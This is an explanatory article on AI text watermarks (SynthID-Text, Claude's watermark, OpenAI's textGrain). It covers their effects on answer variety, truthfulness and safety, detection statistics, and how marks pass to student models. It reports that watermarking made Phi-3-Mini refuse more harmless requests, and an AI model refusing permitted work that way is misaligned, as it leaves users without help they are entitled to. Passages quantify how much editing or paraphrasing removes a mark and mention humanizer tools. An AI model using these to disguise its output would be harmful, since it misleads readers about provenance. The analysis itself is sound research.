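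Five answers to one prompt are weak evidence, and the unmarked model's answers were not very inventive either. But the result is consistent with how the method works. In the published algorithm, the seed for the first word of an answer comes from the last four tokens of the prompt. The same prompt therefore gives the same seed, which makes the same first word likely. That word becomes part of the next context, which makes the same second word likely, and so on. Once two answers differ by one word, the next four words get different seeds, and the answers can diverge further.

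The effect should therefore be strongest in openings. This matters much more to someone who wants five opening lines for a wedding speech than to someone who asks five different questions. If thirty students use the same prompt to write an essay, their teacher might also see more identical first sentences than before, though no published experiment has counted them.

Keyvan suspects that common short phrases could also make answers to different prompts more alike. Google's single-answer tests could not have detected this.

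### Truthfulness, safety and refusals

Companies train their chatbots to be truthful, to refuse dangerous requests and to answer harmless ones. Verma and colleagues tested whether watermarks disrupt this behavior. They compared unmarked answers from seven open models (1.5 to 27 billion parameters) to answers marked by a green list (δ = 2 and γ = 0.25 in their examples) or by Aaronson's rule.

The truthfulness test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GPT-4o-Mini scored the answers. In the main comparison, all four models scored lower with either watermark, and the green list lowered scores more. Scores fell both on questions with a single right answer and on questions that allow many different replies, such as which animals can add numbers as well as humans.

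The effect on safety varied by model. The next table shows the changes that Verma and colleagues reported. The harmless requests only sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

| Model | Refusals of harmless requests | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Up 14.2% with the green list, 43.5% with Aaronson's rule | Fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | Down 7.0% and 9.1% | Up 1.2% and 3.9% |
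| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Almost unchanged | More |

Phi-3-Mini looked safer with a watermark only because it refused more requests of every kind. Perplexity had little relation to how truthful or safe an answer was, so it could not have revealed these changes.

Green lists can change what a model does, as well as how it phrases it, because they change the probabilities of randomly chosen words. For example, the word "dangerous" may be red in a context where the model was about to give a warning, while a word that begins a harmful instruction may be green.

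The result for Aaronson's rule is more surprising, because the rule preserves the average probabilities. Verma and colleagues suggest that the rule restricts the randomness of each answer and so leads the model to produce different text. This does not explain why refusals would become more common overall.

A fixed key might change how often a model refuses requests. Chat software usually ends every prompt with the same few markers. If the random numbers for the first word of the answer depend only on those markers and the key, they are the same for every question. Suppose an answer starts with either "Sure" or "I", as in "I can't help with that". If the numbers are 0.5 for "Sure" and 0.7 for "I", Aaronson's rule picks "I" whenever the model gives it a probability above 34 per cent, and "Sure" otherwise. A model that would otherwise have a 40 per cent chance of refusing each borderline request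 might refuse all of them with this key and none with another.

This explanation would account for large swings in both directions, and running the experiment with many keys would test it. It fits the truthfulness results less well, because a random key should help some models and hurt others, but all four scored worse. Aaronson's rule can also cause repetition within an answer if the software keeps no list of used contexts, and that repetition might lower the scores.

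The same weakness could affect SynthID-Text, whose published algorithm also derives the first seed from the end of the prompt. Its tournament leaves the choice partly to chance, so any swing would probably be smaller. Verma and colleagues did not test SynthID-Text, and their models are far smaller than current chatbots. They also worked at a temperature of 1, where the problem is greatest. In one of their tests, the damage became appreciable only above 0.6, but many services use about 0.7.

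Larger models are not reliably less affected by watermarking. In one family of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, as model size increased, the green list had a smaller effect on safety but Aaronson's rule had a larger one. Truthfulness fell at every size.

As a remedy, Verma and colleagues had the marked model write several answers and used a separate scoring model to choose the best. They proved a lower bound on the result:

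average score of the best of *n* marked answers − average score of one unmarked answer ≥ *C*√(log *n*) − ε

Here ε is the loss caused by the watermark, and *C* is a positive constant that depends on how much the scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better of two answers scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four scores 1.03 above it. In the experiments, choosing the best of two to four answers was enough to match or exceed the unmarked model, and it hardly weakened detection.

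The comparison favours the remedy, though, because an unmarked model would also improve if it wrote four answers and kept the best. The method therefore hides the watermark's harm without removing it, and it needs several times as much computation. It didn't work at first with Aaronson's rule, because the marked model wrote the same answer every time. Verma and colleagues had to put some ordinary randomness back into the choice, and doing so gave up the guarantee on the average probabilities.

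### Code and languages other than English

Many of the complaints about Claude's watermark came from programmers who worried that it would harm their code. Anthropic replied that the watermark has no effect where a program needs an exact term and a negligible effect on the actual code.

In the test by Nemecek and colleagues, SynthID-Text lowered the share of correct programs by three percentage points on one of the two models. On the other, any effect was too small to measure. The detector did little better than chance on code from either model, so the watermark was almost useless for identifying generated code and may have made some of it worse. The EU's exemption for source code therefore looks sensible.

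A three-point loss would matter to a programmer if it were permanent. A watermark that preserves the average probabilities should cause no such loss on average over many keys, so testing more keys could show whether the watermark or one unlucky key was responsible. But programmers using Claude get whatever key Anthropic has chosen, so an unlucky key would still be a problem for as long as the company kept it.

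There is much less evidence about languages other than English. Google's side-by-side test used English questions. Nemecek and colleagues noted in September that no company had published results for its deployed watermark broken down by language or user group. OpenAI has since published detection rates for the EU's 24 official languages, but these do not measure writing quality. The effect of a stronger watermark on texts in languages such as Romanian is therefore still unknown.

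### Whether outsiders can tell that a model is watermarked

A reader who cannot spot a watermark in one answer may still find it by querying the model many times. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, detected the watermark this way without knowing the key. Using a test designed for green-list watermarks, they sent the model many similar prompts and checked whether the same few preceding words always favoured the same next words, a pattern not expected from an unmarked model.

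The testers ran a model with SynthID-Text themselves, and their test detected the watermark with near certainty. Two other tests, designed for different families of watermarks, did not detect it, as expected. The successful test requires a correct estimate of how many preceding tokens determine the seed. If the testers assume too many, their prompts cause the model to reuse a context, and the software then leaves the next word unmarked. The test would be harder if the software kept its list of used contexts across several answers.

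The experiment confirms that SynthID-Text is not strictly undetectable, because a program can measure its effect on word choice without the key. Finding that effect took thousands of carefully built prompts, so the result doesn't contradict the quiz, in which readers saw ten marked answers.

Jovanović and colleagues also tested the Gemini 1.5 API and found no reliable sign of a watermark. This matched Google's statements at the time, which mentioned watermarking only in the app and on the website. The researchers could not test the marked version because the app and website could not handle so many similar prompts. Google and Anthropic now also mark text from their APIs, so this obstacle is gone. If someone had run this kind of test regularly, the results could also help to date the start of Google's watermarking.

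### The comparison that is still missing

As of early December 2026, no outside researchers seem to have published a comparison of a current Claude or Gemini model with and without its watermark. Nemecek and colleagues could check only one of Anthropic's claims on Claude itself, that the watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens, and it held. They had to test quality on open models, and they warn that evidence about a published method is not evidence about a company's version of it. The two can differ in their number of rounds and in how they treat repeated contexts and manage keys.

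Access to a detector would not solve this, because a detector shows only whether a text is marked. Measuring the watermark's effect on wording requires unmarked text from the same model, which Anthropic does not offer. Most people still cannot test a text for Claude's mark at all, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

A decisive experiment would compare watermarked and unmarked answers from the same version of a model, using the same prompts and settings. It would also need a second unmarked group, generated with different random seeds, to measure how much answers vary without a watermark. The prompts should include long essays, stories and poems as well as everyday questions, code and several languages. Each prompt should run many times, because a loss of variety can't be detected from a single answer.

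Readers would then compare answers without knowing which were marked. Some pairs should contain two unmarked answers, so that researchers can measure how often people see differences that aren't there. In a separate task, readers would see sets of five answers to one prompt and judge which set offers more choice. To detect a 51 to 49 preference reliably, the experiment would need about 20,000 judgements, excluding ties, which is several times as many as in Google's side-by-side test.

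Software could measure features of wording that readers overlook. *Signature vs. Substance* (2025), which compared four watermarks, counted how often each part of speech occurred, sorted texts into positive, negative and neutral, and recorded the length of words and sentences. Counts of individual words and repeated phrases would be useful additions. Detecting a 10 per cent change in the frequency of a word that appears once in a thousand words would take about 1.6 million words in each group, or more if the word clusters in a few texts. A company could easily generate that much text.

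The experiment should use many keys to test the method's guarantee. It should also test the company's actual key to show what customers get, because the results could differ if that key happens to favour certain openings or common phrases.

Anthropic and Google could run this experiment now, or publish matched answers for others to study, as Nemecek and colleagues recommend. Outsiders can already run much of it on OpenAI's models, because API customers can switch textGrain on and off. The results would apply only to textGrain, which works differently from SynthID-Text, but they would be the first independent figures for a watermark used by a large AI company.

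For Claude, older models offer a partial substitute. Anthropic added the watermark to models such as Opus 4.5 only after August 2026, so anyone who saved answers from these models before then could send the same prompts again and compare. They would have to use the default settings, because Anthropic warns that the mark may otherwise be missing from some of these models. They would also have to confirm with the detector that the new answers are marked. The comparison could not rule out that Anthropic had changed something else. Still, a large difference in wording would be hard to dismiss, and a close match would support the company's claim better than anything it has published about Claude.

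## What a detection result does and does not show

A watermark detector can report a watermark in a text that has none (a false positive) or miss one that is there. Raising the detection threshold reduces false positives but causes more missed watermarks, so whoever sets it has to decide which mistake is worse.

Puccetti thinks it is worse to attribute a person's writing to AI than to overlook AI text, and researchers generally design their tests accordingly. They set the threshold so that 1 per cent of unmarked texts exceed it, and report how many marked texts the detector finds. This makes studies easier to compare, but 1 per cent is a lot for a widely used detector. If people submitted ten million unmarked texts, it would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. Puccetti suggests that companies with heavy traffic may want to allow only one false positive in a million, which would reduce the 100,000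 errors to ten.

Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google's published detector for SynthID-Text has two thresholds. Scores above the higher one count as watermarked, scores below the lower one count as unwatermarked, and anything in between is "uncertain". This avoids giving a verdict on short texts when the evidence can't support one, but a detector that often returns "uncertain" isn't much help to a teacher or an editor.

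### Why length matters

The same share of green tokens is stronger evidence of a watermark in a long text than in a short one. If the green list covers half the vocabulary and 60 per cent of a text's *T* tokens are green, the surplus over chance is 0.1*T* and the standard deviation is 0.5√*T*. Dividing the surplus by the standard deviation gives *z* = 0.2√*T*, so the score doubles when the text is four times as long.

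| Tokens | Green tokens | *z* | Unmarked texts that would score as high by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 1.4 | about 800 in 10,000 |
| 200 | 120 | 2.8 | about 25 in 10,000 |
| 400 | 240 | 4.0 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 6.3 | about 1 in 7 billion |

A stricter threshold requires more text. If 60 per cent of a text's tokens are green, the text needs about 135 tokens, or 100 words, to pass a threshold with a 1 per cent false positive rate. To pass a threshold that allows only one false positive in a million, it needs about 565 tokens, or more than 400 words.

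The calculation in the last column of the table treats the colours as independent coin tosses. *TextSeal* checked this kind of calculation on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. For all the watermarks it tested, including SynthID-Text, the actual false positive rate closely matched the calculated one down to about 1 in 10,000. The detectors counted each repeated combination of words only once.

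Wikipedia articles don't represent every kind of writing, and a threshold that works for one language may not work for another. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) tested six watermarks in eleven languages and found that some apparent detection failures were caused by badly set thresholds. Detection also varied, mostly between language families. Few other tests would have revealed this variation. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) reviewed the major benchmarks for watermarks in text, images and audio, and found only one that reported results by language, culture or population group.

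### Why facts and code carry weaker marks

Only tokens with plausible alternatives add evidence of a watermark, so two texts of the same length can provide different amounts of it. Suppose a watermark makes 70 per cent of the tokens in a short story green. In a factual report, half the tokens might be names, figures and set phrases with no plausible alternative. Those tokens are green only half the time, so the report's green share falls to 60 per cent. The story needs 100 tokens to reach a *z* of 4, and the report needs 400.

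Computer code allows little choice of wording and tends to be short. When Nemecek and colleagues generated programs with and without SynthID-Text from the same random seed, 25 to 31 per cent of the samples were identical character for character. On one of the two models, fewer than one sample in a hundred reached 200 tokens.

Anthropic's watermark also covers translations, but the source text limits the choice of words. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) classes translation as a low-entropy task and found that existing sentence-level watermarks perform weakly on it. A translated news report may therefore need to be longer than an original story before a detector can detect the watermark.

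A better detector can recover some of the evidence. The one in *TextSeal* uses a small language model to estimate how much choice there was at each position, and gives more weight to positions with more choice. Without this weighting, an unmarked text would reach the typical marked text's score about once in 63,000 cases; with it, about once in 1.6 million. The watermark was the same, so the improvement did not affect the wording.

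Companies could also switch the watermark off where the next token is nearly certain. Nemecek and colleagues note that no company has disclosed whether it does this. If a detector finds nothing in a piece of code, the code may never have carried a mark.

### How many marked texts detectors find

Published detection rates vary widely. Puccetti tested six watermarks that raise the probability of certain tokens, using two small open models that continued passages of web text. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text's non-distortionary setting on two open models tuned to follow instructions. The false positive rate was 1 per cent in both studies. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites results for SynthID-Text from a larger benchmark that Liang and colleagues published in 2025.

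| Watermark | Text | Share of marked texts found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that favour certain tokens | 200 tokens | 96–100% | Puccetti |
| The same six | 50 tokens | 83–96% | Puccetti |
| The same six | Half the words replaced with synonyms | 48–99.5% | Puccetti |
| SynthID-Text | 200 tokens | 39% | Nemecek and colleagues |
| SynthID-Text | 400 tokens | 56–59% | Nemecek and colleagues |
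| SynthID-Text | Unedited | 99.8% | Tamim and Khan |
| SynthID-Text | After moderate paraphrasing | 49.8% | Tamim and Khan |

Detection rates for unedited text range from 39 to nearly 100 per cent, mostly because the tests differ. Puccetti's watermarks change the model's probabilities, which makes them easier to find. Detection also depends on the model. In the benchmark that Tamim and Khan cite, a detector found 85.8 per cent of green-list texts from one model but 33.4 per cent from another under the same conditions.

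The lower figures are probably the better guide for chatbots, because their tuning leaves less room for a watermark. The first detection rates OpenAI measured for textGrain also support this. But Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector that averages the *g*-values, and companies may have better ones. Nobody outside Anthropic or Google knows how often their detectors miss a marked text.

Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark may be less reliable in free-form text just above the Code's 200-token limit than in very long text. If Claude's detector performed like the one Nemecek and colleagues tested, it would miss about six out of ten answers just above the limit.

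### What editing does to a watermark

Most people edit a chatbot's text before they use it. With SynthID-Text, a token keeps its mark only if it and the four tokens before it stay the same. If an editor changes one token in ten at random, about 59 per cent of the tokens keep their mark (0.9⁵), and a detection score of 6.3 standard deviations would fall to about 3.7. If the editor instead rewrites a single paragraph containing a tenth of the tokens, almost 90 per cent of the tokens keep their mark.

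*ByteMark* (2026) deleted about 15 per cent of the words in marked texts and, in a separate test, inserted random tokens equal to 15 per cent of their length. For four of the five watermarks it tested, including SynthID-Text, the AUC stayed above 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. *ByteMark* notes that a high AUC doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at the original threshold. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 and a 1 per cent false positive rate finds only half the marked texts.

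How often detection succeeds after heavier editing depends on the watermark. When Puccetti replaced half the words with synonyms, the detector still found 99.5 per cent of the texts watermarked with a fixed green list on one model, but only 48 per cent of those watermarked with the weakest method on the other model. Rijo reported that detection of OpenAI's textGrain fell to 17 per cent after a quarter of the words had changed.

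Paraphrasing weakens a watermark more because it changes most of the wording at once. According to Tamim and Khan, a single paraphrase by ChatGPT brought detection below 30 per cent for every watermark in the 2025 benchmark. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Translation replaces every word, and Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the watermark doesn't survive it.

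Newer methods may make watermarks easier to detect after text has been altered. *TTMark* (2026) ties the watermark to pairs of tokens instead of single ones. This raised SynthID-Text's detection rate by 13.3 percentage points, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, when an AI model rephrased 30 per cent of each passage. The gain was 12.3 points when the model instead translated the same share into another language and back.

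These studies all measure changes that could happen in ordinary use. People can also deliberately remove a watermark, or forge one so that a text seems to come from a model that did not produce it. Puccetti found that making removal harder tends to make forgery easier, and vice versa.

### When few texts are marked

Most matches can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose a publisher uses a threshold of *z* = 2.8 to check 10,000 unmarked manuscripts of 200 tokens each, plus some marked ones. About 25 of the unmarked manuscripts will exceed the threshold by chance. The next table assumes that the detector finds 80 per cent of the marked ones.

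| Marked manuscripts in the pile | Correct matches | False matches | Share of all matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 25 | 76% |
| 100 | 80 | 25 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 25 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 25 | 0.3% |

The detector and the threshold are the same in every row. Only the number of marked manuscripts changes, yet a match goes from being probably wrong to almost certainly right. In general, if *b* is the share of texts that are marked, *d* the share of those that the detector finds, and α the false positive rate, the probability that a flagged text is really marked is

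*db* / (*db* + α(1 − *b*))

Anthropic says that its key makes it possible to "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude". That probability depends on both the score and how common Claude's text is among the texts people check. A match is less likely to be correct when someone tests every letter a newspaper receives than when they test only letters that already look suspicious.

The same reasoning applies when the detector finds nothing. A teacher might believe that one essay in ten is marked and use a detector that finds 39 per cent of marked essays with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, as in the test on 200-token texts. A match raises the probability that an essay is marked from 10 to 81 per cent, but a negative result lowers it only to about 6 per cent, so the teacher learns very little from it.

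### Asking many detectors

For now, as the news technology body IPTC points out, someone who wants to check an anonymous letter has to try each company's system in turn. Every additional detector adds a chance of a false positive, just as every additional key does. If 20 detectors each have a false positive rate of 1 per cent and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one flags an unmarked letter is

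1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

With 100 detectors, the overall false positive rate would be about 63 per cent. To keep the overall rate at 1 per cent, each of the 20 detectors would need a false positive rate of about 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000. A marked text with 60 per cent green tokens would then need about 270 tokens, instead of 135, to reach the detection threshold. Adding companies to a shared system therefore makes short texts harder to recognise, even if every detector works as well as before.

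This matters for the Code's interoperability deadline in February 2027. A tool that sends a text to several companies' detectors has to correct for the number of detectors it uses. It can't do that properly if each company returns only a yes or a no, based on its own threshold. Nemecek and colleagues report that detectors calculate a score internally, but their public interfaces return only a verdict. They recommend a common interface that returns scores with stated error rates.

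A public signpost, the Code's other main option, largely avoids the problem because the user runs only one test. It also spares companies from processing each other's queries. But editing could damage a signpost hidden in the wording.

A watermark is also harder to detect when the marked text is a small part of a long document. For example, a block of 400 marked tokens, 70 per cent of them green, has a *z* of 8 when tested alone. The same surplus of green tokens gives a *z* of only 2.5 in an otherwise human report of 4,000 tokens, and 1.6 in one of 10,000. In the experiments in *TextSeal*, a test of the whole document no longer detected such a block at the 1 per cent level once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens.

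One remedy is to test each section separately, but running many tests again raises the chance of a false match. *TextSeal* corrects for the number of sections it searches and still found the 400-token block in a document of 12,000 tokens. When the block was split into five pieces scattered through a document of 8,000 tokens, each piece was too short to be detected after the correction. A report with a few AI-written sentences on every page is therefore harder to recognise than one with a single AI-written chapter.

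### What a match says about the author

A correct match is evidence that a particular model produced some of a text's wording. It doesn't establish that the model was the text's author, or that no person helped write it. Anthropic states that a watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". The table shows how Claude's detector would probably respond to five texts of about 1,000 tokens.

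| Text | Likely result | Did Claude handle it? | Did Claude write it? | Did a person write it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An essay that a student copied from Claude | Match | Yes | Yes | No |
| A student's own essay, which Claude rewrote | Match | Yes | Much of the wording | Yes, originally |
| A journalist's article, which Claude translated | Match | Yes | Only the translated wording | Yes, in another language |
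| An employee's report, which Claude proofread | No match | Yes | No | Yes |
| An essay that a student copied from an unmarked chatbot | No match | No | No | No |

Small corrections, like those in the proofread report, leave little evidence of a watermark. If Claude changed 30 of the report's 1,000 tokens and all 30 were green under a green-list watermark, the report would have about 515 green tokens, compared with the 500 expected by chance, and *z* would be only 0.9. If Claude instead rewrote half the report and 60 per cent of the new tokens were green, *z* would be about 3.2, which is a match for a detector with a threshold of 2.8 but not for one with a threshold of 4.

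Nobody knows how much a model can edit a person's text before a detector flags it. Detectors calculate the false positive rate for text with no watermark at all, and Nemecek and colleagues found very little published evidence on text that a person wrote and a model then edited. They also warn that someone who disputes a match has to rely on the tools of the company whose detector reported it.

The translated article may cause more trouble than the essay. Its author did the research and wrote every sentence, but an editor who runs the translation through a detector gets the same result as for an article that Claude invented. An article in Monash Lens similarly points out that if a researcher uses Claude to put hard-won findings into fluent English, the paper would carry the same kind of watermark as a list of generic productivity tips. In The Scholarly Kitchen, Todd Carpenter, who heads a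 standards organisation for publishing and libraries, argues that readers will judge an author by a yes-or-no flag even though it doesn't show how or why the author used AI.

In rare cases, even the claim that the model handled the text can be wrong. *TextSeal* found that a model trained on another model's watermarked output can learn to reproduce traces of the watermark. Text written by the student model might then produce a match, even though the original model never handled it.

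A negative result proves even less. The last two rows of the table have the same result, but a person wrote one text and a chatbot wrote the other. Anthropic lists many reasons why Claude's own text may show no mark, including that the passage is short, someone has edited it heavily, or the model predates the watermark. Each company's detector also checks only for its own key, so if Claude's detector finds nothing, the text could still come from ChatGPT or an open model on someone's laptop.

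### How forensic detectors go wrong

Services such as Pangram and GPTZero judge a text by how it is written, so their mistakes have different causes. Anthropic mentions some habits they can pick up on, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". They may mistake the writing of a person with similar habits for AI-generated text.

The best-known example concerns people who write in a second language. As Meyer recounts in *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers*, Stanford researchers tested seven detectors in 2023, and the detectors flagged more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. They made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, probably because the non-native speakers used a smaller vocabulary, which made their words easier to predict. When the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the non-native speakers' essays in more sophisticated language,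 the detectors classified them as human-written.

Later detectors may have reduced this bias against non-native writers. *A flag is not a verdict* describes a test of four detectors in which three produced no false positives and the bias did not reappear. The detectors more often erred by missing AI text. After software had reworded the text to sound more human, one detector found only 22.5 per cent of it and another 2.5 per cent.

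Detection can be less reliable on short texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), the detector RADAR flagged 61 per cent of human-written texts of 50 words at a threshold meant to allow 1 per cent false positives. Another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, kept its false positives at 1 per cent, but its detection rate fell from 72 to 32 per cent. A third, Binoculars, held steady at 50 words. But in *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), Binoculars flagged 29.4 per cent of human-written passages of 10 tokens at a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false positives. RADAR would have looked like the best choice for short texts if only detection rates had been compared.

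The Stanford result doesn't carry over directly to watermarks. A watermark detector checks words against a secret key, and a small vocabulary doesn't make a person's words fit the key, provided the detector handles repetition properly. Non-native writers could still be flagged more often because they have more reason to use AI for translation or polishing. Those flags would be correct, but a school that treated them as proof of cheating would still penalise non-native writers more. Meyer expects this, since schools and employers have already used unreliable detectors to punish people.

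Matches on several of a student's essays are much stronger evidence from a watermark detector than from a forensic one. A watermark detector's false positives occur mostly by chance. If the rate is 1 per cent, a student who submits ten unmarked essays has a probability of about 10 per cent of at least one false match, but only 0.4 per cent of two or more. A forensic detector that mistakes a student's style for AI may do so in every essay.

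## Other ways the rules can affect wording

AI developers often train models on text that other models wrote. If that text carries a watermark, the new model may learn to favour the same words in the same places, although its developer never added a watermark and does not know the key.

### Models that learn from watermarked text

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with the open model Llama 2 7B in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. They had a watermarked copy of the model, the teacher, write 640,000 passages of 256 tokens, then trained an ordinary copy, the student, on these passages. The student then wrote without any watermarking software. The table shows how well a typical 200-token text by the student matched the teacher's key, and how much the student repeated itself.

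| Teacher's watermark | Preceding tokens that set the pattern | Chance that an unmarked text matches the key as well | Repeated three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | 0 | 1 in 500 trillion | 5% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 1 | 1 in 1.25 million | 4% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2 | 1 in 10 | 3% |
| Aaronson's rule | 2 | 1 in 33 quadrillion | 34% |
| Aaronson's rule | 3 | 1 in 170 | 17% |
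| Aaronson's rule | 4 | 1 in 3 | 11% |

The student learned a single fixed green list almost perfectly, but much less when the pattern depended on more preceding tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible one-token contexts and about 6 billion billion four-token contexts. Most long contexts never occur in the training text, and learning which words the key favours after one context does not help the student predict which it favours after another.

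The last column matters more for style. Before this training, 3 per cent of the model's three-token sequences were repeats. The student of the four-token version of Aaronson's rule barely learned the watermark, yet 11 per cent of its three-token sequences were repeats, because it had copied the repetition in the teacher's text. A side effect of a watermark can therefore pass to another model even when the watermark pattern does not.

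SynthID-Text should avoid this problem because it leaves repeated contexts within an answer unmarked. But it does make separate answers more alike, and a model trained on many such answers might learn to vary its openings less. This is conjecture, as no published experiment seems to have tested it.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) looked for fainter traces. They trained Llama 1 on 100,000 instructions and answers written by Llama 2, some of them marked with a green list that depended on the two preceding tokens. When only 5 per cent of the training text was marked, a test using Llama 1's probabilities still found the trace, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. A test using only its answers needed about 10 per cent marked text and hundreds of thousands of tokens.

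Context length also mattered in a separate test, in which all the training text carried a green-list watermark and the detector scored 30,000 tokens of the student's output. A match as strong as the one found would occur by chance about once in 16 billion cases when the watermark used two preceding tokens as context, and about once in 25 when it used four.

A reader would hardly notice traces like these. The student models' benchmark scores stayed about the same on average, and the training text changed their style whether or not it was watermarked. When asked for three ways to protect the environment, the original Llama 1 answered and then added fragments of a marking scheme. After training on either watermarked or unwatermarked text, it gave three short tips.

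*TextSeal* extended the result to SynthID-Text in 2026. A large model wrote solutions to mathematics problems using one of three watermarks, each based on the three preceding tokens, and a smaller model learned from them. All three watermarks left a trace in the smaller model, but the test that detected it scored more than a million tokens. The smaller model trained on SynthID-marked solutions solved 75.2 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.5 per cent for one trained on unmarked solutions.

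Marks built into a model's weights can also pass to another model. *MarkTune* (2025) trained a student model to imitate the output probabilities of a marked teacher model of the same size. The detector found the mark in 91.6 per cent of the student's texts, compared with 98.2 per cent of the teacher's.

A student model can pick up a mark without reading marked text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, but a mark still appeared in the form of those answers and in the student's choice of solution strategy. Such a mark could affect writing more visibly than a pattern in single words, but someone would have to build it into the scores deliberately, which Article 50 does not require.

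The published version of SynthID-Text uses the four preceding tokens to determine which words to favour, so a model trained on text from Gemini or Claude should pick up little of the pattern unless it is trained on a great deal of that text. Even then, the model would favour different words after different phrases, whereas a fixed green list would give it a general preference for certain words, which readers could eventually notice.

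A model trained on watermarked text can learn the pattern without the key, but testing for the pattern requires the key, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a new model has picked up Gemini's watermark. Secret keys probably also limit the effect on wording. Each company's key favours different words in the same context, so preferences learned from several companies' text should partly cancel out. A company that trained each new model on its own marked text and kept the same key could instead reinforce its key's preferences. Both effects are conjecture for commercial models. Further training on ordinary text weakens a learned watermark, and in the experiments of Gu and colleagues it removed the watermark altogether.

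### Notices and labels

The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI need not affect the model's wording, because a company can put the notice in a banner above the chat. If the company instead instructs the model to identify itself when asked, the model adds a sentence to those replies.

An instruction to disclose AI use might also influence the rest of the writing. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) analysed a public collection of 256,000 AI answers, each written by a model that had been given a randomly assigned principle, such as being helpful or being honest. Models told to be honest used the phrase "rather than" more often. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that a general instruction can change phrasing. It is only conjecture that a disclosure instruction would do the same.

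A label on published text doesn't change the text, but the label's wording determines what readers learn about it. In academic papers, where disclosure of AI use is often voluntary, the wording varies. Zamaraeva and colleagues say in a footnote that "we did use AI to assist with writing some of the sections". In *Not X, but When*, a study of AI phrasing in Mandarin, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) say they used a language model for "refining and polishing the language of the paper".

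In The Scholarly Kitchen, Carpenter lists every tool used for an article, including speech recognition, autocorrect, Claude for criticism and Gemini for a literature search, and says that none of them wrote the text in the usual sense. A label that said only "made with AI" would be true of both that article and one that a chatbot wrote from start to finish.

Evidence on how readers respond is limited. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a POLITICO article in which Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge refers to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated. The summary gives no figures and does not separate text from images and video, so it cannot show how much a label would reduce readers' trust in a news article, or whether one wording would reduce it less than another.

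If labels do put readers off, publishers have a reason to use the exception for texts that a person has reviewed. The review has to cover the substance, but an editor who is already checking the facts may well rewrite awkward sentences too. Labelled and unlabelled articles could then differ in style because of the editing, though this is also conjecture.

### What writers and companies might do to avoid a mark

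The exception for standard editing gives writers a reason to ask a chatbot for corrections instead of a new version. A corrected letter keeps most of the writer's own phrasing, so the rule could preserve some individual style. Companies could encourage this with a separate proofreading mode that makes only small changes, but those that watermark everything their models write have little incentive to do so. No public usage data show whether writers are asking for corrections more often or companies are adding such modes in response to the rule.

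Fear of a mark could affect more people than the mark itself. A cautious press officer who has read Axios's warning about AI signatures on press releases might stop using Claude even for light corrections, which probably leave too little of a mark to detect. In OpenAI's survey, some ChatGPT users said they would use it less if its text were watermarked, but the survey did not test whether they actually would.

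Goedecke writes in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that some people who like em-dashes have stopped using them because they fear readers will take their writing for AI. An article from McGill University predicts that models will soon use fewer em-dashes too. Neither source gives figures, but the example suggests that people already change their writing in response to a supposed sign of AI. With a watermark, however, writers cannot see which words to avoid.

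Writers who want to remove a watermark that no reader would notice may change far more of the text than they need to. Suppose a SynthID-marked text scores 6.3 standard deviations above chance. If a writer changes one token in five at random, only about a third of the tokens keep their mark (0.8⁵), and the score falls to about 2.1, which is low enough to escape a detector with a threshold of 2.8.

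Raschka similarly says that software that removes watermarks has to edit many positions because it cannot locate the evidence of the watermark, and that this could make the text worse. The Scholarly Kitchen names several "humanizer" tools that reword AI text to avoid detection, and suggests that people might also combine passages from different chatbots. Both methods would probably change the style more than the watermark did, but there is no count of how many people use them in response to the EU rules.

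A watermark is easier to detect when the model has more words to choose from, which gives companies an incentive to make their models' wording more varied. A provider that struggled to meet the Code's standard could raise the temperature or train its model to write more varied prose. But *TextSeal* notes that modern reasoning models have very little entropy as a result of their training, and a company would be unlikely to give up accuracy for a stronger watermark. No company has said that it changed its model's style to make its watermark easier to detect.

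### Where AI mannerisms come from

The timing suggests that watermarks did not cause the habits readers recognise in AI writing, such as "it's not X, it's Y" or the frequent use of certain words, though some readers suspect they did. Anthropic says that AI detection software looks for such habits, and that this is fundamentally different from checking for a watermark.

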